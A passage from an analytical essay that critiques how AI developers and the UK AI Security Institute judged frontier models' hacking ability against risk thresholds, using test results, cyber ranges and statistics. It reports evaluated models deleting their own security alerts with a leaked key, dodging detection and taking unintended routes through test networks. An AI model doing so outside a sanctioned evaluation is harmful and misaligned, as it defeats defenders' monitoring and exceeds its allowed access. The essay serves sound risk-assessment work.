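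xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used a shorter version of the argument in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Grok 4 solved 43% of the puzzles in CyBench, a public set of 40 CTFs, so that test was far from saturated. xAI nevertheless rested its decision on whole attacks. Outside testers had found the model weaker than a human professional at end-to-end hacking, and xAI concluded that it was enough for Grok to refuse clearly harmful requests. For biology and chemistry, where it considered the model stronger, xAI added filters on specific topics.

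xAI did not name the outside testers or publish their scores. A human professional is also an odd yardstick for misuse. The people who gain most from an AI's help may be much less skilled than a professional, and they could gain a lot from a model that is also less skilled than one.

### OpenAI's cyber range and CyScenarioBench

OpenAI has published more detail about how its models do on whole attacks. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for four models on the same 15 cyber range scenarios. OpenAI also published the four models' results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

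| Model | OpenAI's cyber range | CyScenarioBench challenges solved | Average success rate on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 (53%) | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 (80%) | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 5 of 11 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 of 15 (93%) | 7 of 11 | 26% |

Each scenario on the range is worth nearly seven percentage points, so small changes look large. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex because it failed one scenario, Firewall Evasion, that the older model had passed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score fell from 81.8% to 60% only because OpenAI added four scenarios.

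OpenAI's notes on individual scenarios are more informative than the totals. In Binary Exploitation, the model has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy of the program elsewhere on the network, figure out how it works and attack the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI told them which memory addresses to use. GPT-5.3-Codex worked out the whole attack without this help.

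The notes also show that a "fail" can hide a completed attack. In a scenario called EDR Evasion, security software locks the model out for a time if it sets off too many alerts. GPT-5.3-Codex set them off, but then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and captured the flag. OpenAI had not meant to leave the key there and removed it. The model failed from then on, and OpenAI recorded a fail. That is a reasonable score for the skill OpenAI wanted to test, but real networks also contain forgotten keys, and the model had completed an attack by finding one.

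On CyScenarioBench, a model has to choose between branching paths, obey constraints and recover when the network is in an unexpected state. Irregular built its scenario tests because models had mostly saturated its single-task tests, including the ones it rated hard. When it announced the scenario tests in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, no model had solved any of them. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none in February 2026. Eleven weeks later, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 scenarios, and each success cost 2.7 times less than with GPT-5.4.

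Google and OpenAI responded differently when their models scored zero on multi-stage attacks. Google treated Gemini 3 Pro's zero on v2 as enough to keep the model below the CCL. GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar zero on CyScenarioBench, but OpenAI treated it as High because it had passed the company's own three tests, including the cyber range. The companies used different tests and thresholds, so neither decision shows that the other was wrong. But OpenAI's caution looks justified, since its models solved nearly half of CyScenarioBench one release later.

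With GPT-5.5, OpenAI applied a narrower version of the argument to the higher, Critical threshold. The model had passed 14 of the 15 scenarios on the range, so OpenAI could no longer argue that it was generally unable to complete whole attacks. OpenAI instead argued that GPT-5.5 was too weak at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities to devise novel attacks on hardened targets.

OpenAI's main evidence was VulnLMP, a test in which a model spends several days searching for flaws in widely used software, including browsers. GPT-5.5 found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control over what a program did, but again it never turned a flaw into a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this to the model's poor judgment about which leads to pursue and how to develop them. Just over four months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

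### The UK government's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tested models from several developers on the same simulated networks. The best-known, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network without any passwords and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for this.

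The evaluators group the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. They give credit for each milestone (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026), so two models that both fail to finish can still get different scores.

Until April 2026, no model had completed the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the range.

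OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range soon afterwards, which neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.4 had done. OpenAI's system card reports one success in ten attempts, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports two, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three. AISI thought that GPT-5.5's success might mean it could attack small company networks with weak security, once someone had given it a way in. This falls short of OpenAI's definition of High, which refers to "reasonably hardened" targets. AISI's range also had no active defenders.

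A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April but got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the failure did not show whether the model could attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model, which AISI received later, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. AISI noted that its estimate of what the best models can do had changed without a new model release.

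Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but models completed it later than the 32-step range. The number of steps in an attack is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

Models that anyone can download are some months behind the frontier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

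AISI has since built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

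Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The result is limited because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely and its successor succeeded completely, which shows how quickly models can gain the ability to finish an attack.

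### Uplift without a whole attack

Even a model that cannot complete an attack might be above a threshold, depending on how the developer defined it. Google's CCL concerns uplift, and a model can help attackers a great deal without completing an attack itself. Google acknowledges this in its account of the tests, writing that "full or partial automation" of key skills could cut the resources an attack needs.

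A model that automates only part of an attack could still make attacks much cheaper. Suppose a model did all the weaponization for almost nothing and was useless for everything else. It would fail every v2 challenge, but on Google's average cost figures it would cut the cost of an attack by 36%. An attacker with a fixed budget could then afford about 56% more attacks (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). If the model also did all the reconnaissance, the saving would be 55%, and the attacker could afford more than twice as many attacks as without the model.

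No model has shown that it can do this, and money is not an attacker's only constraint. An attacker who lacks the skill for a later phase gains little from cheaper early ones. But the example shows that a model could save an attacker a lot of money without completing a single attack. Google's account of the verdict doesn't give its estimate of the saving from the phases Gemini 3 Pro could handle, or say how large a saving would count as "sufficient uplift". A reader would need both figures to judge whether the model was below the CCL.

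The v1 challenges may be better evidence on this point than the v2 ones. They test the separate skills that make attacks cheaper, and Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all the hard v1 challenges. Google relied on v2 and so gave most weight to whether the model could act alone, although its threshold concerns how much the model helps people.

The argument fits OpenAI's High threshold no better, because a model can also reach High by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, without completing an attack. Irregular's December 2025 tests of GPT-5.2-Codex show that the two abilities can differ widely. The model solved no challenges on CyScenarioBench, but OpenAI reported that it succeeded 80% of the time on Irregular's separate tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $5.90 per success.

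Those tests may have been too artificial to show that the model could find flaws that matter in a real attack, but that is a separate argument. The score of zero on CyScenarioBench is evidence about whether the model can complete an attack from end to end, and is nearly irrelevant to whether it can find such flaws.

By April 2026 Irregular had found that GPT-5.5 gave significant uplift to novice and moderately skilled hackers, and that it might remove existing bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Irregular still had doubts about how well these abilities would carry over to real attacks, partly because the model was weak at staying hidden.

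### How quickly a zero can turn into success

A model that completes no whole attacks may still be close to completing most of them. If an attack has n steps, and the model succeeds at each one with probability p independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability pⁿ. For a 32-step attack like The Last Ones, small increases in p have a large effect on the probability of completing it.

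| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chance of no success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | Less than 0.1% |

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the attack about 3% of the time, and will probably fail in all of ten attempts. At 98%, it completes the attack about half the time. A developer that counts only completed attacks sees almost no difference between 80% and 90%, and then a large jump between 90% and 98%.

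OpenAI also notes, in its system card for GPT-5.5, that errors compound across the steps of a biology experiment. It expects a qualitative shift in ability once the success rate at each step passes a fairly high level. The same reasoning applies to a chain of hacking steps.

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would fail at about three of the 32, so it would nearly always fail to complete the attack alone. But if a person with the right skills could get it past those three steps, the model could still provide uplift by doing the other 29, which would be most of the person's work.

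Real attacks are less regular than this, because steps differ in difficulty, a model can often retry a step, and an early mistake can spoil a later one. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Under the simple calculation, a model with that average would succeed at each step about 95% of the time and complete the whole attack in about 22% of runs. Opus 4.6 completed the whole attack in none of its ten runs, which would happen by chance only about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence that a few steps were much harder than the rest, and the way GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 also suggests this.

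If one hard step is holding a model back, a score of zero gives even less warning. A model that reliably completes 31 of 32 steps but can never do the other will fail every time. If the next version learns that step, it will succeed nearly every time. The results of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy fit this pattern, although many small improvements could also have produced them.

Developers can get more warning by counting the steps a model completes in an attack. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, so models were well into the attack before any had finished it. But step counts can mislead, as Cooling Tower shows, and so can trends. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Within about three months, it reported that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far outperformed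 that trend.

### The developers' best reply

A developer could answer that a below-threshold verdict covers only the model tested, so it can be correct even if the next model crosses the threshold. Google did not say that Gemini's successors would stay below the CCL. It tests new models as they arrive, and it kept protections in place for Gemini 3 Pro even though that model was below the threshold. A zero on v2 is also fairly strong evidence, because Google ran at least ten attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

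On uplift, the developer could argue that the stages a model cannot complete are the ones that matter. If a model does the routine work but cannot decide which flaw to pursue or how to recover when something unexpected happens, an attacker still needs an expert, and experts are scarce. Skilled groups might work faster, but few new groups would become able to cause severe harm. Rodriguez and colleagues, who tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, similarly judged that AI was mainly adding speed and scale to attacks rather than giving attackers breakthrough abilities.

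This argument is good for a model that clearly cannot manage the difficult stages of an attack. It weakens as the model masters more of them, and a count of completed attacks does not show how many it has mastered. Speed and scale alone can also cause severe harm. Google's threshold requires only that expected harm rise far enough, not that new people become able to carry out attacks, and OpenAI's High threshold explicitly refers to "scaling cyber operations".

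The point about testing each model separately is also hard to reconcile with Google's own safety strategy. Under its "safety buffer", Google DeepMind assumes that if a model is below the alert threshold, no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the CCL. Gemini models have been above the alert threshold for hacking since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google can no longer rely on that assumption for them. It responded by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro more heavily. Google has not published an alert threshold for v2. A threshold based on the number of stages completed could restore part of the buffer, but one based on completed attacks might give no warning until a model could already carry them out.

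## The argument that models are not consistent enough

A model that completes an attack once may fail when it tries again. OpenAI relied on this argument when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold in November 2025, and again for GPT-5.2-Codex in December. Both models scored well on hacking tests, but OpenAI thought they still made too many mistakes.

### OpenAI's claim

In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that High capability "requires sustained consistency in cyber operations". It added that a pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", is incompatible with the large-scale operations that define High. It repeated both statements a month later in its assessment of GPT-5.2-Codex.

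Consistency was one of the three skills OpenAI had found in every severe incident it studied. Attackers need it partly because doing a lot of damage requires repeating an operation many times, and every error adds to the cost. Errors also expose the attacker, since some security systems look for large numbers of attempts.

OpenAI's definition of High does not mention consistency. OpenAI could fairly reply that the definition implies it, because a model that needs a person to watch it and correct its errors has not removed the bottleneck to scaling.

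### How OpenAI measured consistency

OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, the public set of attacks on web software. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (*CVE-Bench*, 2025) built it from 40 flaws that appeared in the US government's vulnerability database in May and June 2024, all with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. An attack succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as crashing the site, reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. To show that the flaws were exploitable, the researchers reproduced an attack on each one, which typically took 5 to 24 hours of work, including setup.

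OpenAI ran 34 of these tasks without describing the flaw or providing the source code, and it scored single attempts. Its experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward. This makes the tasks suitable for testing consistency, because a model that often fails on simple flaws is unlikely to be reliable on difficult ones.

Scores rose quickly. The original paper's headline result, in March 2025, was that the best agent Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues tested, which ran on GPT-4o, exploited at most 13% of the flaws. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80% in November and GPT-5.2-Codex 87% in December. GPT-5.3-Codex, the only one to meet OpenAI's mark, scored 90% in February 2026.

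### The gap between 87% and 90%

A gap of three percentage points is too small to show that GPT-5.3-Codex was more consistent than GPT-5.2-Codex. The standard error of a score is how much it would typically vary if OpenAI repeated the test. For a success rate p over n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 34 tasks and three runs of each, n is 102, so the standard error is about 3.3 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and 3.0 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The standard error of the difference is √(3.3² + 3.0²), or about 4.5 points.

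The observed gap is about two-thirds of a standard error, and statisticians usually want about two before they call a difference real. If the models were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least three runs ahead more than a quarter of the time. OpenAI would need about 900 runs per model, or 27 per task, to distinguish true rates of 87% and 90%.

This calculation simplifies by treating all 102 runs as independent. If OpenAI only wanted to compare the models on these 34 tasks, the real error could be smaller, because a task that a model always solves or always fails adds no randomness. The error could be larger if the results are meant to apply to web flaws in general, because three runs of one task give less information than one run each of three different tasks. OpenAI similarly warned in its GPT-5.2 system card that its usual method can make confidence intervals too narrow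 on very small test sets.

Any pass mark will separate some models that are nearly alike, so a narrow miss does not discredit the test. But to rule out a capability, a developer must be confident that the model is below the mark. A score of 87% on 102 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 94%. On this test alone, OpenAI could not be confident in December that GPT-5.2-Codex was less consistent than the model it treated as High in February.

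OpenAI called the two models' CVE-Bench results comparable, though it described the newer model as slightly less prone to errors. Its February decision also rested on the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex had done much better. In one scenario the model has to control a hacked machine over an unreliable connection, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to do this reliably. The newer model may well have been more consistent, but the range gave better evidence of this than CVE-Bench did.

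The next release narrows down the unpublished pass mark. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench but still met every threshold. If the pass mark had not changed since December, GPT-5.4 Thinking must have scored above 87% and below 90%, which is only one or two more successful runs than GPT-5.2-Codex had.

Irregular also counts successes over repeated runs, and its tests give little sign that consistency improved between December and February. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it also re-ran its challenges on two older models.

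| Irregular's tests, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on network attacks, slightly worse on vulnerabilities and about the same on evasion. GPT-5.2 Thinking equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all three, although OpenAI had written in December that GPT-5.2 models had no plausible chance of reaching High. Irregular ran the older models with different software around them, which may explain part of these differences. GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 79% on network attacks in December, 11 points more than in the re-run, so the set-up clearly affects the scores.

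### What a first-attempt score measures

An average of 87% could come from a model that solves each task 87% of the time, or from one that always solves 87% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second model has gaps in its knowledge but is perfectly consistent, so an attacker could rely on it to exploit any flaw it knows how to exploit.

OpenAI could show which kind of model it had by reporting the share of tasks the model solved in all three runs. That share would be about 66% for the first model (0.87³) and 87% for the second. OpenAI published only the average, so readers cannot tell how much of the 13% failure rate came from inconsistency.

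A successful first attempt can also contain many errors. In one run that Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues describe, a team of agents tried 12 attack inputs, all of which failed, before extracting the data by another method. The run counted as a success because CVE-Bench checks only whether the attack eventually worked, though a defender of a real site might notice the failed inputs. OpenAI also describes models working through many commands and tools in an "almost brute-force approach".

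The test's grading had faults too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited CVE-Bench, which several of them had helped to create. One check searched the database log for a command that makes the database pause, and counted an attack as successful even if the command had never run. This raised measured performance by 32.5%. Another check let agents contact a forbidden server directly instead of through the website they were supposed to attack, and fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

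*CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that improve themselves as they work, says the benchmark's creators fixed these problems in version 2.0. OpenAI was still using version 1.0 in April 2026. The audit's figures come from much weaker agents, so they are not a valid correction to OpenAI's scores. Lenient grading is also safer than strict grading when a developer wants to rule out a capability, because a model that falls short even with undeserved successes would also fall short without them. But lenient grading makes a difference of three runs even harder to interpret. Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend reporting statistical significance with benchmark results.

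### When an attacker can simply try again

OpenAI's argument assumes that failures are costly to an attacker. Irregular's December tests of GPT-5.2-Codex allow a rough estimate of their direct cost. OpenAI published the results as a cost per success, which is the total spent on the model divided by the number of successful runs, so it includes the cost of failed runs. Multiplying it by the success rate gives the approximate cost of one run, which is also what a success would cost if the model never failed.

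| Irregular's tests, December 2025 | Success rate | Cost per success | Approximate cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | $5.90 | $4.70 |
| Evading detection | 49% | $17.90 | $8.80 |
| Simulated network attacks | 79% | $32.80 | $25.90 |

A perfectly reliable model would have saved an attacker about $1 to $9 per success. Google's researchers priced an expert attacker's time at $500,000 a year, or roughly $250 an hour, so even the most expensive success in the table costs about as much as eight minutes of an expert's work. Real attacks have other expenses, and these challenges are simpler than real targets, but the cost of retrying is unlikely to deter attackers.

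Retries can make up for a model's unreliability if the attacker can tell whether an attempt worked, if a failure does no lasting harm, and if the model has some chance of succeeding each time. Searching for vulnerabilities often meets these conditions. An attacker can download a program, run it on a private machine and let the model attack it until an exploit works. Nobody else sees the failed attempts, and the victim encounters only the finished exploit. Retries also need little supervision. When GPT-5.3-Codex gave up on one of Irregular's challenges or asked for a hint, the testers used a standard command to make it continue.

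One of the two ways a model can reach the High threshold is by finding and exploiting operationally relevant vulnerabilities. A model that found such a vulnerability in one attempt out of five could be nearly as dangerous as one that found it every time, which is a serious problem for the consistency argument.

### When a failure gives the attacker away

A failed attempt against a live network can alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders notice a failed attempt with probability d and then shut the attacker out. The chance of breaking in before anyone notices is p / (p + (1 − p)d). If the attacker moves from target to target until the first detection, the average number of successful break-ins is p / ((1 − p)d). In the table, defenders are assumed to notice half of all failures and never notice a success.

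| Success rate per attempt | Chance of breaking into one target | Average break-ins before first detection |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 66% | 2 |
| 87% | 93% | 13 |
| 90% | 95% | 18 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 198 |

If defenders never noticed failed attempts, every model in the table would eventually break in. When defenders can detect failures, a somewhat unreliable model still does well against one target, but reliability largely determines how far a campaign can spread. Reliability matters most when a single detection ends the whole operation, for example because defenders find the exploit and software makers fix the flaw everywhere. OpenAI was right that consistency matters for such attacks.

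The same figures don't justify drawing the line between 87% and 90%. A model that fails one run in ten still makes occasional mistakes, so by OpenAI's stated standard it should also have been below High. OpenAI can answer that it never said GPT-5.3-Codex was High and only declined to rule it out. That is reasonable, but the same reasoning applies nearly as well to GPT-5.2-Codex.

If the main concern is whether a model would be detected, Irregular's evasion tests are more relevant than CVE-Bench, and their results hardly changed from model to model. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 49% of the time in December and 52% in the re-run. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 53% of the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking 48% and GPT-5.5 54%. OpenAI treated these last three models as High, even though they were about as likely to be caught as GPT-5.2-Codex, which it had judged below High. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking also failed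 the cyber range scenario that locks out an attacker who sets off too many alerts.

### One attempt for websites, twelve for puzzles

OpenAI scored its other tests far more generously, requiring one success in 12 attempts at a professional CTF and one in 16 at a range scenario. A model could pass a range scenario while failing more than 90% of the time, but OpenAI treated failure in 13% of runs on CVE-Bench as disqualifying.

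There is a reasonable case for using both measures. The CTFs test whether a model has a skill at all, and allowing many attempts makes testers less likely to overlook it. CVE-Bench tests whether the model is dependable. But a model must do well on all three tests to count as High, so failing the most strictly scored one can be enough to keep it below High. A model that exploits every flaw within a few attempts could pass the CTFs and the range but fail CVE-Bench. For an attacker working on a private machine, it would be almost as useful as a model that passed all three.

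Scoring CVE-Bench by the best of 12 attempts might have raised GPT-5.2-Codex's December result to nearly 100%, unless the model always failed the same tasks.

Publishing both measures would show how much a model's success depends on retries. AISI did this for GPT-5.5 on its expert-level hacking tasks, and OpenAI included the results in that model's system card. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the tasks on a single attempt and 90.5% within five, with margins of error of about 16 and 13 points. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and 71.4%, both with margins of nearly 20 points.

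Models are much less consistent on longer attacks than on CVE-Bench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model performs well on individual steps but less well over long sequences. Results on CyScenarioBench imply that GPT-5.4 succeeded in only about 20% of its attempts at the challenges it could solve at all, and GPT-5.5 in about 41%. Both models were much less reliable on whole attacks than GPT-5.2-Codex had been on websites, and OpenAI treated both as High.

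## The argument that tests are easier than real targets

A model that attacks reliably in a test might still fail against a real company, because the company has defences that the test leaves out. A developer who makes this argument accepts the score but denies that it measures the ability named in the threshold. The argument has some force, because hacking tests differ from real attacks in ways that the testing organisations have described.

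### What the tests leave out

In February 2026 OpenAI listed the shortcomings of its three cyber tests. CTFs contain only attack paths that their designers scripted, and they test technical skills in isolation. A real campaign also involves coordinating several operations, inventing false identities, tricking staff by email, disguising malicious activity and adapting when the victim responds. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The cyber range is more realistic, but it has no defenders or monitoring that could interrupt an attack. It also has less clutter than a network that people have worked in for years, so a model can find the best route more easily. OpenAI repeated this list almost word for word in March, when it assessed GPT-5.4 Thinking.

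AISI reports similar gaps in its own ranges, which lack active defenders and defensive software. It adds that the ranges do not penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts, such as trying hundreds of passwords.

These differences make a test easier than a real attack, but others make it harder. CVE-Bench consists of open-source applications, whose code anyone can download, but OpenAI doesn't let the model read that code. Reading it would probably help. According to The Decoder, the security company XBOW found that Claude Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code. AISI stops each range attempt after 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), but Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point, and an attacker could pay for more.

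Clutter can also help an attacker. In one of OpenAI's range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to eavesdrop on network traffic and break faulty encryption. Instead, it intercepted system logs that another service was sending across the network and found the password in them. OpenAI fixed the oversight but described the method as realistic. A real network probably contains more such oversights than a test network, because nobody goes through it to remove unintended routes.

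OpenAI lists only differences that could make a score too high. It acknowledges elsewhere that longer runs or better tools could raise its models' scores, but someone who read only the list would conclude that the scores could not be too low.

### From "could fail" to "would fail"

The argument runs as follows:

1. The test lacks something that protects real targets.
2. That protection would stop some attacks that succeed in the test.
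3. So a model could pass the test and still be unable to attack a real target.

The argument that tests are easier than real targets is sound, but it shows only that the model might be unable to attack a real target. Judging the model below threshold requires evidence that it is unable to, and if nobody has tested it against defenders, there are no test results showing that it fails against them.

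Suppose a model completes an attack on an undefended network in 90% of runs. Its success rate against the same network with defenders is 90% multiplied by the share of those attacks that the defenders would fail to stop. That comes to 4.5% if they would fail to stop 5% of the attacks, and 72% if they would fail to stop 80%. Without a test against defenders, the developer knows only that the rate is between zero and 90%, and a developer that judges the model "below threshold" is in effect guessing that the rate is near the bottom of that range.

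AISI and OpenAI have both avoided this mistake. After Mythos Preview completed an undefended range, AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. OpenAI listed the gaps in the same document in which it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It cited them as reasons it was not certain the model had reached High, not as grounds for rating it below High.

The lack of defences in the tests mattered little while models were failing them, because a model that cannot attack an undefended network cannot attack a defended one either. Once a model passes, the developer needs to know how much defences would hinder it.

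How much a gap matters also depends on the threshold's wording. One route to High requires attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so the lack of defenders in tests is directly relevant. The other requires a model to find and exploit vulnerabilities, which an attacker can do on a private machine with no defenders. Other companies' thresholds differ in the same way. In the Frontier Model Forum's list, one of Meta's thresholds concerns company networks protected by best practice, such as installing every security update and requiring more than a password to log in. Amazon's concerns the discovery and exploitation of valuable new vulnerabilities, and doesn't mention defences.

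### Adding defenders

OpenAI began to close the gap in February 2026 with EDR Evasion, the range scenario that locks a model out for setting off too many alerts. EDR stands for endpoint detection and response, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. The model has to break into a machine, find the network's rules for detecting intruders, and use them to avoid detection.

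GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario after OpenAI removed the leaked key that had let it delete its own alerts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking failed it in March. GPT-5.5 passed in April, eleven weeks after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's better results on the range to its persistence at exploitation.

The change from fail to pass might reflect only a small improvement, because one success in 16 trials counts as a pass, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 16 about 44% of the time. Irregular's separate tests of evasion showed almost no improvement. The scenario's defences are also automatic, with rules the model can read, whereas a human security team could disconnect the machine or change every password. But the result shows that a developer could not safely have assumed in February that automatic defences would keep stopping its models.

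Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, measured the effect of defenders more directly. They ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender, which could strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. The first two rows of the table show results for the most effective defensive set-up.

| Network | Attacker's success without a defender | Attacker's success with a defender |
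|---|---|---|
| Test network of 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Test network of 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 of 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network exercise | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 of 13 machines |

These results support the developers' premise, because a score on an undefended range can greatly overstate what a model would achieve against an active defender. But the effect depends heavily on the defender. When a smaller model defended the company network, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had. But it then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

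Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that cyber ranges with AI defenders will not saturate, because the defenders will improve along with the attackers. They work for a security company and a provider of cyber ranges, so they have a commercial interest in this approach. Improving defenders would keep scores below the maximum but also make them harder to interpret, because a low score might mean that the attacker is weak or that the defender is strong. To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer would need a defender no better than those real victims have.

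### Clutter, decoys and hidden routes

A third test, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), includes both defences and irrelevant machines. Only 43 of the 156 machines in its eight networks lie on the attack route. Some networks have anti-virus software or an AI defender that reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. Others restart machines during the attack, so the model has to keep a way back in.

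GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems tested, but completed only 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks on average. When the researchers told it about the specific weaknesses, it completed 46.3%. The same model passed 14 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's own range. These results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted a scenario as passed after one success, while Liu and colleagues averaged over three attempts and stopped each after two hours.

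Clutter seems to have held the models back more than defenders did. Models wasted many steps on machines with no weakness. In one case they broke into a company wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords they needed next. In a separate test on web applications, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. OpenAI was therefore right that a test on a tidy network overstates a model's ability.

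The models coped better with anti-virus software. When it deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they were poor at staying hidden and repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoy services meant to expose intruders. This could have stopped them if someone had been watching and had acted quickly enough.

### Real systems are not always harder

The argument that tests are easier than real targets assumes that real targets have protections that tests lack. Some people are confident that they do. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, a summary of a news story, quotes a remark that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

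AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of several models on a copy of the cloud platform that AISI's researchers use. The copy held no real data but had the same defences and detection systems as the real platform. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to see.

One model found a five-step route that gave an ordinary user access to other people's work, at a cost of less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers had not known about the flaw and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the models' autonomous activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials.

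The exercise began inside the platform and tested whether the monitoring detected the models, not whether a security team would have stopped them in time. But this was a real system run by people who study AI hacking, and one of its two alert systems detected nothing. Organisations with less expertise may well be easier targets.

The British government found something similar in its public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of work across nine government organisations, in which teams using AI models made 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in tokens. One flaw would have let an outsider run code on a government project's build system by posting a specially written comment. The teams already knew about some of the weaknesses, and other protections made some of them harmless, so the findings matter less than their number suggests,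 as the realism argument predicts. Human experts also designed the search and checked the results, so the exercise is evidence of what models can do with skilled help, not alone. The Centre warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities.

### GPT-5.5 against real software

VulnLMP, the days-long search for flaws in real, well-protected software, gave OpenAI better evidence on the Critical threshold than a list of gaps. GPT-5.5 could read the source code and pursue many lines of investigation in parallel. It had to choose where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a promising flaw into a working exploit.

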